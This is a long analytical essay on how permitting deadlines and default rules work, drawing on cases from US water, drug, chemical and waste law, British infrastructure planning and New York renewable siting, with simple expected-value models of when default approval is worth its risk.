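Section 401 of the Clean Water Act is the closest American parallel to a veto with a time limit. A company that wants a federal licence for a hydroelectric dam must ask the state to certify that the dam will meet water quality standards. If the state refuses, the federal government cannot issue the licence. But the state must act within a reasonable time, "which shall not exceed one year", or it loses its veto. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses dams, may then decide without the state's certification.

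For years, states and companies got around the one-year limit. PacifiCorp, an electricity company, applied to FERC in 2004 for a new licence for its dams on the Klamath River, and in 2006 it asked California and Oregon for certification. Cozen O'Connor's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Strict One-Year Deadline on State Waivers* reports that in 2010 the company and the states agreed to put the certification decisions on hold while they worked on a plan to remove the dams. PacifiCorp would withdraw its requests before each year ended and refile them, which supposedly gave the states another year. More than a decade after the first request, neither state had decided. Sensiba and Gerard (2019), lawyers writing just after the court ruling that ended the arrangement, call withdrawing and refiling "common industry practice".

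A company might agree to this because a state that needs more time could otherwise refuse certification, which blocks the licence. PacifiCorp could also keep running its dams under the old terms while it waited. The deadline was supposed to help applicants, but it was of little use to PacifiCorp, so someone else had to enforce it.

The Hoopa Valley Tribe, which lives downstream and had no part in the agreement, went to court to challenge FERC's ruling that the states had kept their veto. The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the tribe in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC*, a 2019 opinion by Judge David Sentelle. It held that refiling the same request did not start another year, so California and Oregon had lost their right to object. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December, as Troutman's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Clean Water Act Section 401 Case* reports.

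The ruling did not settle how different a second request must be to count as a new one, which according to JD Supra the court did not need to decide. FERC nevertheless applied the decision widely. In one case, California's water board and a local water agency had signed no agreement, but FERC found from their correspondence that the board expected the agency to withdraw and refile every year, and had sometimes "specifically requested" it. According to the Troutman Energy Report, FERC treated this as an agreement and refused to limit the ruling to future requests. FERC later accepted that a state might keep its veto after some withdrawals, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC's Clean Water Action Section 401 Waiver Analysis Continues to Evolve* (2021).

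These decisions made the one-year limit binding, but with some harm to the public. States that had followed a common practice lost the power to protect their rivers, whether or not the dams met the water quality standards. Like the tribe, the people who depended on those standards had not agreed to the delay.

### A tie that made policy

Authorities also miss deadlines because their members disagree. In 2021 one of FERC's five seats was vacant, and the remaining commissioners split two to two over a rule for electricity auctions.

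Some proposals to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) take effect by law if it does not act within 60 days. This happened with a proposal from PJM Interconnection, which runs the power grid in a large part of the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in later years. Some electricity buyers also own plants, and they could push the auction price down by offering their own capacity below cost. A minimum price rule prevents this by raising such offers. In 2019 FERC approved extending the rule to plants with state subsidies, such as wind farms and nuclear stations, according to Utility Dive. Two years later PJM proposed to undo most of the extension. FERC could not act because its vote was tied, so the new rule took effect "by operation of law", as Morgan Lewis' *PJM's 'Focused' Minimum Offer Price Rule Takes Effect by Operation of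 Law* (2021) explains.

No majority had chosen PJM's proposal. Commissioner Mark Christie would have rejected it and opened an investigation to find a better one, according to S&P Global (2021). In *Commissioner James Danly Statement*, Danly complained that FERC had "abandoned its responsibility" to stop state subsidies from depressing prices.

But three of the four commissioners opposed the old rule, which default refusal would have preserved. Christie and Commissioner Allison Clements agreed that PJM had to abandon it, and the chairman, Richard Glick, said "good riddance" to it, as RTO Insider reported. When members agree that something must change but not on what should replace it, default approval favours whoever drafts the proposal, in this case PJM.

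Opponents asked FERC to reconsider, and that request also failed because FERC did not act on it, according to FERC's summary of the case. Before 2018 they could not have gone to court, because there was no decision to appeal. Congress then amended the law to allow appeals and to require the commissioners to explain their positions in writing. According to the law firm Bracewell (2023), a federal appeals court treated the tie as if FERC had approved the proposal, and upheld it based on a joint statement by the commissioners in favour. A legislature that adopts default approval could also require written explanations, so that courts and the public at least learn why an authority did not decide.

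### How authorities avoid approving by accident

The threat of default approval can change what officials do before the deadline. Federal agencies have 270 days to answer requests to install broadband equipment on public land, and the House committee reports that 36% of reviews by the Bureau of Land Management and the Forest Service took longer. The American Broadband Deployment Act would make silence count as approval for these requests too. If the agencies kept working at the same pace, more than a third of applications would be approved without a decision, but the agencies would more likely find ways to avoid that.

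The simplest way for an agency to keep silence from counting as approval is to refuse the application in time. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city and the company Extenet had agreed to extend the time limit for an antenna application. On the last day of the extension, the city turned the application down as incomplete. A federal court found that the city had not violated the time limit, even though the city had not raised the problem at the start. California's water board also kept its veto this way when two irrigation districts wanted new licences for dams on the Tuolumne River. It denied certification within the year and left the districts free to apply again. In *Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC* (2022), the appeals court that had decided the Hoopa Valley case accepted this as a valid decision.

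Officials can also delay a decision by finding fault with the paperwork. Hillingdon Council puts an application on hold if it spots any error or omission. The House bill tries to limit this tactic. The authority must cite a published rule for each document it asks for, and a second request has no effect if it raises something the first one left out. The FCC apparently did not know how often cities report missing documents close to the deadline, since it asked about this in 2025.

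Asking the applicant to withdraw works only if the applicant cooperates, but the Section 401 cases show that many do. An applicant who expects to deal with the same officials again has good reason to give them more time. The House bill would allow one agreed extension of at most 30 days.

Several European countries have tried default approval more broadly. In Spain, silence generally counts as approval, but the European e-Justice Portal reports that authorities miss their deadlines "on many occasions", so the rule has not made them punctual. France adopted the principle in 2013. *The positive administrative silence in French law* (Desprairies, 2016) reports that it was still hard to apply two years later because it had so many exceptions. British councils do not use default approval for applications that could affect public safety or health, animal welfare or the environment, as Knowsley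 Council's *Tacit consent* explains. These sources describe how the rules work, but there are few figures on how many applications silence approves or how those projects turn out.

These responses could cancel much of the benefit. The earlier estimate that default approval would raise the chance of 20 bodies all agreeing from 36% to 82% assumed nobody's behaviour changed. If the bodies refused half of the applications they would otherwise have left undecided, each would agree 97% of the time and the overall chance would be 54%. If they refused all of them, it would fall back to 36%. Applicants would still benefit from getting a refusal by a known date, and if the law required written reasons, a court could review them.

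## Which way should the default run when harm cannot be undone?

If a town approves a badly placed antenna, the harm can usually be undone. Medicines and industrial chemicals can cause permanent harm, such as birth defects and cancers, yet Congress wrote default approval into the drug law of 1938 and the chemicals law of 1976. It later removed default approval from both.

### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

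In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, according to the FDA's *1962 Drug Amendments*. The FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments* reports that companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962.

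In September 1960 the company Merrell submitted an application to the FDA for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist new to the agency, reviewed it with two colleagues from other departments. They were "not much of a team", she said later, but they agreed that the application was "incomplete in many respects", according to *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), from Washington's public broadcaster, WETA. *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the file held mostly anecdotes and testimonials from doctors whom the company employed, and that rats had tolerated large doses but nobody had tested whether they absorbed the drug.

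An incomplete application did not start the 60 days, so Kelsey could hold the drug back by asking for more evidence each time Merrell replied. She was still doing this in late 1961, when doctors in Germany linked thalidomide to severe birth defects and its maker withdrew it there. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but few in the United States. About 20,000 Americans had still taken it, because companies could give doctors unapproved drugs to try on patients with almost no supervision.

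Kelsey stopped the clock by requesting more information, the tactic permitting reformers most want to end. Her later requests also raised new matters, which the House broadband bill would not allow. She asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy only after reading in a British medical journal that it had damaged some patients' nerves. Under a similar rule for medicines, Merrell could have ignored the question.

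The 1962 amendments ended default approval and required the FDA to make an affirmative decision. Under the U.S. Code's current *New drugs* section, nobody may sell a new drug unless an approval is in effect, so a drug stays off the market if the FDA makes no decision.

The Cato Institute (2024) doubts that this change would have stopped thalidomide. The FDA had not rejected the drug when the news arrived and might well have approved it. The article quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argue that even the 1962 rules would have let it through. Few laboratories used the strain of rodent that would have revealed the damage, and trials at the time might have been too small to detect it in babies. They may be right about the FDA's methods, but the delay still helped, because the decisive evidence came from abroad while the drug was off the American market.

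### New chemicals after 90 days

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before it began making a new chemical. The EPA could impose restrictions but did not have to reach any conclusion, and if it did nothing, the company could start production. The EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports that before 2016 the agency made formal findings on about 20% of new chemicals and "dropped" the other 80% from review.

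Only some of that 80% got through because officials ran out of time. Michal Freedhoff helped negotiate the 2016 amendments as a congressional aide and ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden. In *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff*, Freedhoff (2026) told senators that staff sometimes took a quick look and felt confident, but at other times did not know enough to be sure, "and the 90-day clock ran out". Nobody has published separate figures for the two groups.

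In 2016 Congress voted almost unanimously to require the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before it went on sale. Congress kept the 90-day deadline, but a chemical now stays off the market if the EPA misses it, so the default is refusal. The EPA estimates that the change multiplied its workload by five. Freedhoff says the agency had advised Congress that the new text would merely codify existing practice, and that the staff who did the reviews were shocked when they read it. She says the agency has never had the resources to meet the deadline since.

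The EPA's figures show how the reviews it completed between June 2016 and April 2025 turned out.

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Prohibited, or held back until further tests | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |

The reviews do more than refuse chemicals. Outright refusals are rare, and a court cancelled nine of the 23, but 44% of the chemicals reached the market with conditions attached. Default approval would have lost those conditions because it can produce only an unconditional yes. Some companies also probably withdrew because they expected a refusal.

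The result has been a long queue. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, counted 453 new chemicals under review on May 28, 2026. Of these, 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. The EPA is not responsible for all of the delay. Of the 427 notices it reported pending in April 2025, 136 were waiting for a signature or more information from the company. Companies also file fewer notices, with 192 in fiscal year 2024 compared with 450 in 2017. The association attributes the early part of that decline to uncertainty about review times. But we can't tell from the totals whether the chemicals companies didn't submit were useful products or ones that would have failed a proper review.

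Both parties accept that the system works badly. The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) counts five congressional hearings since 2025. House and Senate committees each released a draft bill early in 2026, and the main dispute over the Senate draft is what happens when the EPA misses a deadline. Freedhoff told senators that the text was unclear, and that if a review simply ended at the deadline, the country would return to the pre-2016 rules. In *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*, the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, whose own chemist testified for an industry coalition, argues that a missed deadline would not let a chemical onto the market, except perhaps on a special track for chemicals with tightly limited uses. If specialists read the draft in opposite ways, it needs rewriting, because a default rule must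 make clear what happens when the agency does not act.

Even that chemist, Richard Engler, did not ask for default approval. He said his coalition wanted predictable reviews but had taken no position on the 90 days, because "we don't want bad decisions faster".

Congress put the subject off until after the elections, extending the EPA's power to charge companies for reviews only until December 11, 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). The Democrats then gained seats in both chambers (Aidala, 2026, *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*). No Democrat on the Senate committee had fully supported the draft, so a return to default approval now looks unlikely.

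### The break-even probability

Suppose a product brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and causes a loss *L* if it is harmful, and the probability that it is harmful is *p*. Approving it yields (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average, while refusing it yields nothing. Default approval is therefore worth the risk only if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*).

With *B* = 10 and *L* = 50, the break-even probability is 10/60, or about 17%. If *L* is 1,000 and *B* is unchanged, it falls to 10/1,010, or about 1%. A regulator could then be 98% sure that a product was safe and still be wrong to allow it.

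*p* should be estimated for the applications still undecided at the deadline, where it is probably higher than average. Suppose 5 out of 100 products are harmful, and officials quickly settle the 70 easiest cases, which include one of the five. Four of the remaining 30 are harmful, or 13%. Default approval would still do slightly more good than harm on average if *L* were 50, but far more harm than good if *L* were 1,000.

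The formula also clarifies an argument about how sure the EPA should be before it restricts a chemical. Both drafts would let the agency act only if an unreasonable risk is "more likely than not". At the March hearing, recorded in the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (2026), Senator Alex Padilla objected that the EPA could then do nothing about a chemical with a 45% chance of causing cancer in pregnant women. Engler replied that the agency currently wants something like 99% confidence that no harm will occur.

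If restricting a chemical means giving up its benefit, a threshold of 50% is correct only when *L* equals *B*, so it is plainly wrong for Padilla's example. Engler's 99% would be correct if the loss were 99 times the benefit. That ratio may be right for a chemical that causes cancer, but not for one that irritates the skin. A single threshold will be wrong for most chemicals.

### What waiting is worth

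So far we have assumed that refusal is final, but default refusal usually only delays a safe product. Let *D* be the benefit lost during the delay and *q* the share of harmful products that the rest of the review would catch. On average, waiting forgoes a benefit of (1 − *p*)*D* and prevents a loss of *pqL*. Approval at the deadline is therefore better only if *p* is below *D*/(*D* + *qL*).

| What happens without default approval | Break-even if *L* = 50 | Break-even if *L* = 1,000 |
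|---|---|---|
| Product never goes on sale (*B* = 10) | 17% | 1% |
| Review continues and catches all harmful products (*D* = 2) | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Review continues and catches half of them (*D* = 2) | 7.4% | 0.4% |

Waiting weakens the case for default approval, because the loss from the alternative is now 2 instead of 10. But if *q* is zero and the authority would eventually approve the product, the delay achieves nothing. The Cato Institute's argument about thalidomide in effect treats *q* as close to zero, which is wrong because *q* includes whatever the authority learns from other countries while it waits.

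Harm matters less if someone can stop it partway. If a regulator could withdraw a product after 5% of the damage, a loss of 1,000 would shrink to 50, and the first row's break-even probability would rise from 1% back to 17%. Regulators should be careful about counting on this, because the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a product is on the market.

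The rule has several gaps. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *p* for a new kind of product, and if *L* is infinite, the rule forbids anything with any risk. It adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them, though the company may take most of the benefit while its neighbours bear the harm. It also treats each decision separately, but 100 approvals with a 0.5% risk each carry a 39% chance of at least one disaster. Gains from other products can make up for the harm from a bad chemical, but not for a loss that prevents any later gains.

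The default also affects how people behave. Under default approval, a government that wants weaker regulation can cut the agency's staff and let the deadlines pass. This was Padilla's other objection to the Senate draft, and the EPA had lost about a quarter of its staff in the year before he made it. Under default refusal, the same cuts would keep new products off the market, including safer replacements for old ones.

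### Patients who wait

Refusal by default can kill people as well. If a good drug arrives a year late, some patients die who would have lived, but their families rarely know that the delay was the cause. The victims of a bad drug are easy to identify, so officials have more reason to fear approving too early than too late.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half, and he estimated that patients lost more from this than they saved by avoiding useless medicines. But fewer new drugs appeared in Britain in those years too, so the law can't explain the whole decline.

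Better evidence comes from the faster reviews that followed the user fees of 1992. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons at 56,000 years of life at most, which is two-fifths of the lowest estimate of the gain.

This is a good reason to fund reviewers, but it does not support default approval. The FDA still kept unapproved drugs off the market, so it reduced *D* without giving up *q*.

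The same concern applies to chemicals, because a new one often replaces something worse. Senator John Curtis told the March hearing that some aircraft must use a chemical that is worse for the environment in the cargo hold, although the EPA has approved a safer alternative for the passenger cabin. In such cases *B* should include the continuing damage from the old product, which raises the break-even probability.

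### Sending an overdue case upwards

When an office misses its deadline, the law can send the case to a higher body, which must decide it by a set date, rather than treat the silence as approval or refusal. No application is then approved without an official considering it, and the applicant doesn't have to keep waiting for the office that missed the deadline.

In England, if a council misses its deadline for deciding a planning application, usually eight weeks for a small project and 13 for a large one, the applicant can generally appeal to the Planning Inspectorate, a national body. An inspector then decides the case instead of the council and gives reasons, but the applicant has to wait a second time.

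The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) has a much weaker version for chemicals. The head of the EPA would have to explain each missed deadline in writing and "may not delegate" the task, but the case itself would stay where it was. Companies file about 200 notices a year, so if the EPA kept missing nine deadlines in ten, its head would have to sign three or four explanations every week, and these would soon become form letters.

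Escalating decisions to a higher body suits a few important cases but not hundreds of routine ones, because the higher body has less time and usually less expertise. Legislators still have to choose a default, since the higher body may miss its deadline too.

### The hammers of 1984

A hammer provision can also impose a ban automatically. The best-known hammers are in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. Congress was frustrated that the EPA had not written rules for burying hazardous waste, so it gave the agency between 24 and 66 months to decide how companies could safely dispose of each group of waste. If the EPA missed a deadline, the law would in most cases ban all land disposal of that group.

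The EPA finished the first rules almost exactly on time. The publication dates below come from a table by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller.

| Group of wastes | Date of the hammer | EPA published its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 8, 1986 | November 7, 1986 |
| Wastes that California had already restricted | July 8, 1987 | July 8, 1987 |
| First third of the remaining wastes | August 8, 1988 | August 17, 1988 |

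The nine days in the last row may just be the usual gap between signing a rule and publishing it. The default was also less strict for that group, because companies could keep using landfills that met minimum standards if they certified that no practical treatment was available.

For wastes that the EPA added to its list after 1984, the same law set a deadline of six months but no automatic ban. The EPA missed those deadlines and an environmental group sued, according to the EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. The agency then agreed in court to a new schedule. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the deadlines backed by a ban allowed two years or more, and staff working to meet them had little time for anything else. Still, the EPA routinely misses deadlines but met the ones backed by a ban, and the threat of the ban is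 the most likely reason.

A hammer should also change what companies want. A company that expects regulation normally gains from delay, but with a ban approaching, it needs the agency to finish and so has good reason to hand over its data on how to treat the waste. It is much less clear how companies responded than how the EPA did. At least one, Chemical Waste Management, sued the EPA over the last of the main rules, and the court found that the treatment standards for some wastes had to cover more hazardous ingredients. Although the hammers got the EPA to publish on time, that ruling and the environmental group's lawsuit led to four more rounds of rules between 1991 and 1998.

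They also require legislators to do part of the agency's job. According to *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, an article about the law, much of it reads like agency regulations. Congress had to specify which wastes the bans covered and when each ban began. A mistake in a fallback rule is hard to correct once the rule takes effect.

Blocking an activity until an agency acts does not always make the agency meet its deadlines. Since 2016, companies have been unable to sell a new chemical until the EPA rules on it, just as they would have been unable to bury waste if the EPA had missed its deadlines in the 1980s. Yet the EPA misses most of its 90-day deadlines for new chemicals. This is partly because it had a few large rules to finish in the 1980s and now has hundreds of separate reviews. It also faces less political pressure. If the EPA had missed the November 1986 deadline, every company with waste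 solvents would have lost its landfill on the same day, and all of them would have complained to Congress. An overdue chemical review usually holds up only one company, so the EPA can be late 416 times without facing that kind of pressure.

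## Does one authority with fixed criteria decide better than many?

Deadlines and defaults work on one authority at a time. A pipeline that needs permits from ten agencies still has to wait for the slowest. Permitting reformers therefore also want fewer deciders, but people use "one-stop shop" for three different arrangements. A coordinator sets a timetable and leaves the permits with the agencies that issue them. A one-stop office issues the permits itself, under the existing rules. An override authority can also set aside other bodies' rules.

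### A timetable without the power to decide

The main American coordinator is FAST-41, a federal programme named after Title 41 of a 2015 transport law. A company planning a large project can apply to join, and the agencies then work to a common timetable. The Permitting Council, whose members come from 13 federal agencies, oversees the programme. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, the council's executive director mediates if agencies can't agree on dates, and the White House budget office decides if mediation fails. FAST-41 doesn't change the rules the agencies apply, so any of them can still refuse a permit.

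Running reviews in parallel can save a lot of time. Three permits that each take a year would take three years in sequence but only one in parallel. The same number of agencies must still agree, though, so a refusal is as likely as before.

The agency that leads a review can't simply do the others' work either. The Eno Center for Transportation (2026) points out that when the Federal Highway Administration writes the joint environmental study for a project, the other agencies keep their own legal duties. Highway officials may also know too little about shipping, wildlife or water to carry out those duties.

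There is little good evidence on how much time FAST-41 saves. Patel (2025), in a presentation on the council's work, reports that projects it manages finish permitting 25% faster. But companies choose whether to apply, and those that do may have better-prepared projects. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the council's schedules did not allow for risks such as incomplete applications, which made it hard to judge whether the programme had improved reviews.

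### One consent under Britain's Planning Act

Heathrow airport's fifth terminal took eight years to get consent, and it became the standard example of what was wrong with British planning. Under the Planning Act 2008, the developer of a large energy, transport, water or waste project applies for a single development consent order, which replaces planning permission and many other permits. The government settles national need beforehand, in national policy statements that go to Parliament for approval. An inspector examining an application for a nuclear power station therefore doesn't have to hear arguments about whether the country should have nuclear power.

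The Act originally gave most decisions to an independent commission. The Localism Act of 2011 moved them to ministers. The UK government's plan for reforming the system, *Nationally Significant Infrastructure*, says this change brought "democratic accountability". Inspectors now examine each project and make a recommendation to one minister, who decides.

The Planning Inspectorate has 28 days to accept or reject an application. Preparing the examination should then take about three months, and the minister has three months at the end to decide. With the limits in the table below, the whole process should take about 16 months from the application. The averages come from the Planning Inspectorate (2026), which groups projects by the year in which they finished each stage.

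| Stage | Legal limit | 2024 | 2025 | January to mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer prepares the application | None | 28.8 months | 24.4 months | 31.0 months |
| Inspectorate prepares the examination | None | 4.7 months | 4.7 months | 4.7 months |
| Examination | 6 months | 5.7 months | 5.8 months | 5.3 months |
| Inspectors write their recommendation | 3 months | 2.8 months | 2.9 months | 3.0 months |

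On average, inspectors meet both of their legal time limits. Most of the time is spent on preparation, before any legal limit starts to run. Ministers are less punctual than inspectors and can extend their own deadline. Smith (2025), a planning consultant, attributes more than a fifth of all delays to ministers. New Start's *UK infrastructure projects face five-month planning delays* reports a count by the developer Conrad Energy of 163 projects. Only 18.4% got a decision within 16 months, and the average project was almost five months late.

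The system worked well at first. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Delivering net zero, climate resilience and growth* reports that projects took an average of 2.6 years to get consent in 2012, including preparation, and 4.2 years by 2021. Opponents were also going to court much more often. Smith, however, found that the process had lengthened by only about three months since the Act began. The two findings are compatible if Smith counted from the application, because much of the extra time seems to have come before it.

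The nuclear power station Sizewell C largely copies the design of Hinkley Point C, yet its developer spent seven years preparing the application, compared with three for Hinkley. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects Regime* (2025) gives these figures and attributes the longer preparation to the Act's requirement that developers consult the public and many official bodies before applying. The inspectorate could reject an application if the consultation was inadequate, so developers had good reason to consult too much. The government also did not replace its main energy policy statements from 2011 until January 2024, so developers and opponents argued over questions that up-to-date statements would have settled.

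The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025, which became law that December, removes the duty to consult before applying and requires the government to update its policy statements at least every five years. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), the permits that developers still need after the "single" consent can delay construction by six to 18 months, and in January 2025 ministers asked whether the law could treat some of them as granted. A separate fast track for applications already exists, but Regen, an energy consultancy, reports that few developers use it because many think it isn't worth the extra cost.

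The 2026 figures are not a test of these reforms. Only four projects finished their preparation in the first half of the year, after an average of over two and a half years, so most of that work happened before the new Act.

By early 2025 ministers had approved 95% of projects, with over 130 consents in all, according to the UK government. Ministers may find it hard to say no, or developers may be dropping hopeless projects before applying, since two years of talks with officials will usually show them which projects are hopeless. If so, many projects are in effect refused during preparation, when nobody counts the refusals or has to give reasons for them.

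### New York's default permit

In New York, one office issues permits and has limited power to override local laws. An older law gave a state Siting Board much the same powers. Gerrard and McTiernan (2018), in *State Authority to Preempt Local Laws Regulating Renewable Energy Projects*, explain that the board had 12 months to decide on a power plant once officials had declared the application complete. Mondaq reported that by May 2018 the board had approved only one project under that law, a wind farm, and that developers of several others had spent as long as four years trying to get their applications declared complete.

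Governor Andrew Cuomo called the process broken, and in 2020 the legislature replaced the board's role for large wind and solar projects with an Office of Renewable Energy Siting. The current statute, the New York State Senate's *Application, notice, and review relating to major renewable energy facility siting*, puts a deadline on the stage that had caused the worst delays. If the office doesn't say within 60 days whether an application is complete, the application counts as complete. The office then has a year to decide, or six months for sites such as old landfills. If it misses that deadline, the applicant automatically gets a permit, unless part of the project is on land the applicant has no right to use.

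This version of default approval avoids a problem seen in chemical regulation, where an agency's failure to respond could result only in unconditional approval. Within 60 days of a complete application, New York's office must publish either draft permit conditions or a notice that it intends to refuse. If the permit later takes effect by default, the published conditions bind the developer. The wording still leaves a gap. If the office gives notice that it intends to refuse and then misses the final deadline, the permit is apparently granted with only the state's standard conditions.

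By statute, an application that the new office accepts at the first attempt should get an answer within 14 months. Under the old law, a developer could wait four years for the decision period to start and another year for the decision. Actual times under the new law may exceed 14 months, because the office can still find an application incomplete and make the developer try again. The New York State Bar Association notes that the old law already had the one-year limit and the power to override local laws. Any improvement therefore probably comes from the default rules and from the standard permit conditions that the office wrote in advance for all projects.

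Towns can no longer veto a project, but a developer must consult the town before applying. If the town reports that the project would break its laws, the office must hold a public hearing. The office may then decline to apply a local law that it finds "unreasonably burdensome" in view of the state's climate targets. According to JD Supra, the office set aside eight local provisions for one project, Heritage Wind, including some that had changed after the developer applied.

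Several towns sued over the office's regulations and lost. In the appeal court's opinion in *Town of Copake v New York State Off. of Renewable Energy Siting* (2023), Justice Pritzker accepted default permits as a way to keep applications from lingering in "administrative purgatory".

### The board that Congress rejected

In July 1979, during an oil crisis, President Jimmy Carter proposed a much stronger authority for the whole United States. The Energy Mobilization Board would speed up projects that reduced oil imports. Carter's original plan let it waive procedures but not environmental standards, according to the Justice Department. Congress then added to its powers. The Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Committee on Legislation* (1980) describes how the final version would have worked:

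1. The board had 60 days to decide whether a project was a national priority.
2. It had another 60 days to set deadlines for every federal, state and local decision, normally within two years overall.
3. If an agency missed its deadline, the board could go to court or make the decision itself.
4. It could suspend most laws that came into force after the developer had applied, including state and local ones.
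5. It could recommend a permanent waiver of an older federal law, but the President and both houses of Congress had to agree.

In 1979 the House of Representatives voted 250 to 153 to keep the Energy Mobilization Board's power to waive environmental laws (League of Conservation Voters, *Energy Mobilization Board II*, 1979). On June 27, 1980, it voted 232 to 131 to send the final bill back to committee, which killed it. Environmentalists objected to the waivers, while state governments and most conservatives objected to giving unelected federal officials so much power. Many others expected constitutional disputes to cause more delay, and opponents wore badges reading "Even More Bureaucracy" (League of Conservation Voters, *Energy Mobilization Board*, 1980).

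The permanent waiver was probably less dangerous than it sounded. The Energy Bar Association expected it to be "largely academic" because so many people had to approve it. States had more to fear from the board's power to suspend their new laws, which it could do without a vote in Congress. The bill exempted some laws, including those on civil rights, working conditions and water rights, but it still did not pass.

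According to the Congressional Record, Senator Edmund Muskie raised a different problem in the Senate in 1979, which was that the board lacked expertise. He said courts would therefore overturn its decisions more often than those of the agencies it replaced, and it would have to decide the same cases again.

His objection applies to any authority that takes over the work of several specialists. Suppose that each reviewer refuses 5% of good projects and approves 20% of bad ones, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently.

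| | Good projects refused | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5% | 20% |
| Three reviewers, all of whom must agree | 14% | 0.8% |

The single reviewer loses far fewer good projects but approves 25 times as many bad ones. Which arrangement is better depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm they do. Extra reviewers help less if they all rely on the same evidence. A single authority can recover some of the lost accuracy by taking evidence from specialists without giving them a veto, as Britain's inspectors do, but only if it listens to them.

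### Approval by written standards

Another way to keep expert judgment in a faster process is to apply it once, when writing the rules. California's SB 35, a 2017 law, applies in cities and counties that have not met their state housing targets. If a proposed building meets its written standards, officials must approve it, without the usual discretionary hearings or an environmental review. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Reforms Spur Faster Housing Approvals in California* lists the main conditions. The project must:

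- be urban, contain several homes and include enough affordable ones
- not demolish affordable or tenant-occupied housing
- stay out of environmentally sensitive areas
- pay its builders union-level wages

In a study funded by Pew, Moira O'Neill and Ivy Wang compared projects approved under SB 35 with earlier ones that would probably have qualified. In Los Angeles, the median approval time was 2.7 months for 18 SB 35 projects and about seven months for 11 earlier ones. In San Francisco, the median was about four months for nine SB 35 projects, while the only similar project from 2014 to 2017 had taken more than a year. Approvals also became faster in Berkeley, but the results for Oakland and Los Angeles County were unclear because information was limited.

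A cut of about 60% in Los Angeles is large, but the samples are small and the two groups come from different years. Sixteen of the 18 projects consisted entirely of affordable housing, which the city may have wanted to approve quickly anyway. The study also measures approvals, so it doesn't show how many extra homes developers built. SB 35 helps only projects that meet its conditions. A 2023 state audit found that San Francisco still took more than three years on average to approve new housing.

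Written standards move the political argument to the legislature, which has it once instead of at every hearing. Neighbours lose the chance to object to a particular building for reasons the drafters did not think of. That is acceptable for flats, because cities have long experience of what can go wrong with them. But legislators can't write a reliable checklist for something nobody has built before, and as Britain's energy statements showed, even good criteria need regular revision.

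### One gate is also one veto

The main objection to a single authority is that whoever controls it can stop everything. Since July 2025 the US Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land, has required its Secretary to approve every wind and solar permit personally. Critics say this slows renewable energy while fossil fuel projects move faster, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *US House passes permitting-reform bill; Senate still must act* (2025). Under a rule like this, an official can block a project by leaving its permit unsigned.

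By March 2026 the department had begun to consider some solar projects again, but most of the wind farms under review when President Biden left office had dropped out. *Interior bends on solar, but wind energy on public lands remains stalled* (Stevenson, 2026) describes a small wind farm in Wyoming that the department had approved in Biden's last days and that was still stalled. The Trump administration has also used other permits to block wind power, so the sign-off rule isn't the only cause. The Pentagon, which checks whether turbines would interfere with military activity, acknowledged in November that 400 wind projects were stuck in its reviews.

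The administration then used permits to bargain. In October it approved some wind projects to win Democratic votes for a permitting bill, according to *Trump approves wind projects to win over Democrats on permitting reform* (Patteson, 2026). After the Senate passed the bill on November 19, the Pentagon cleared another 41. The head of the clean power industry's lobby group called this a "demonstration of good faith" in the negotiations, according to *Trump administration signals it will stop blocking renewable energy* (Kimball, 2026). The Senate vote did not resolve any real military objections to those 41 projects.

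This is strong evidence about the danger of political discretion, but weaker evidence against merging permits, because the Interior Department added another approval to the existing ones rather than combining them. A president who wants to stop wind farms needs to control only one of the bodies that must approve them, so adding more bodies makes a project easier to block.

Separate authorities are better at preventing the opposite kind of capture, in which developers control the regulator. In the example above, if developers captured one of the three reviewers, the other two would still stop 96% of bad projects, whereas capturing a sole reviewer would let every bad project through. Fixed criteria help against both kinds of capture, provided that someone can sue if the authority ignores them.

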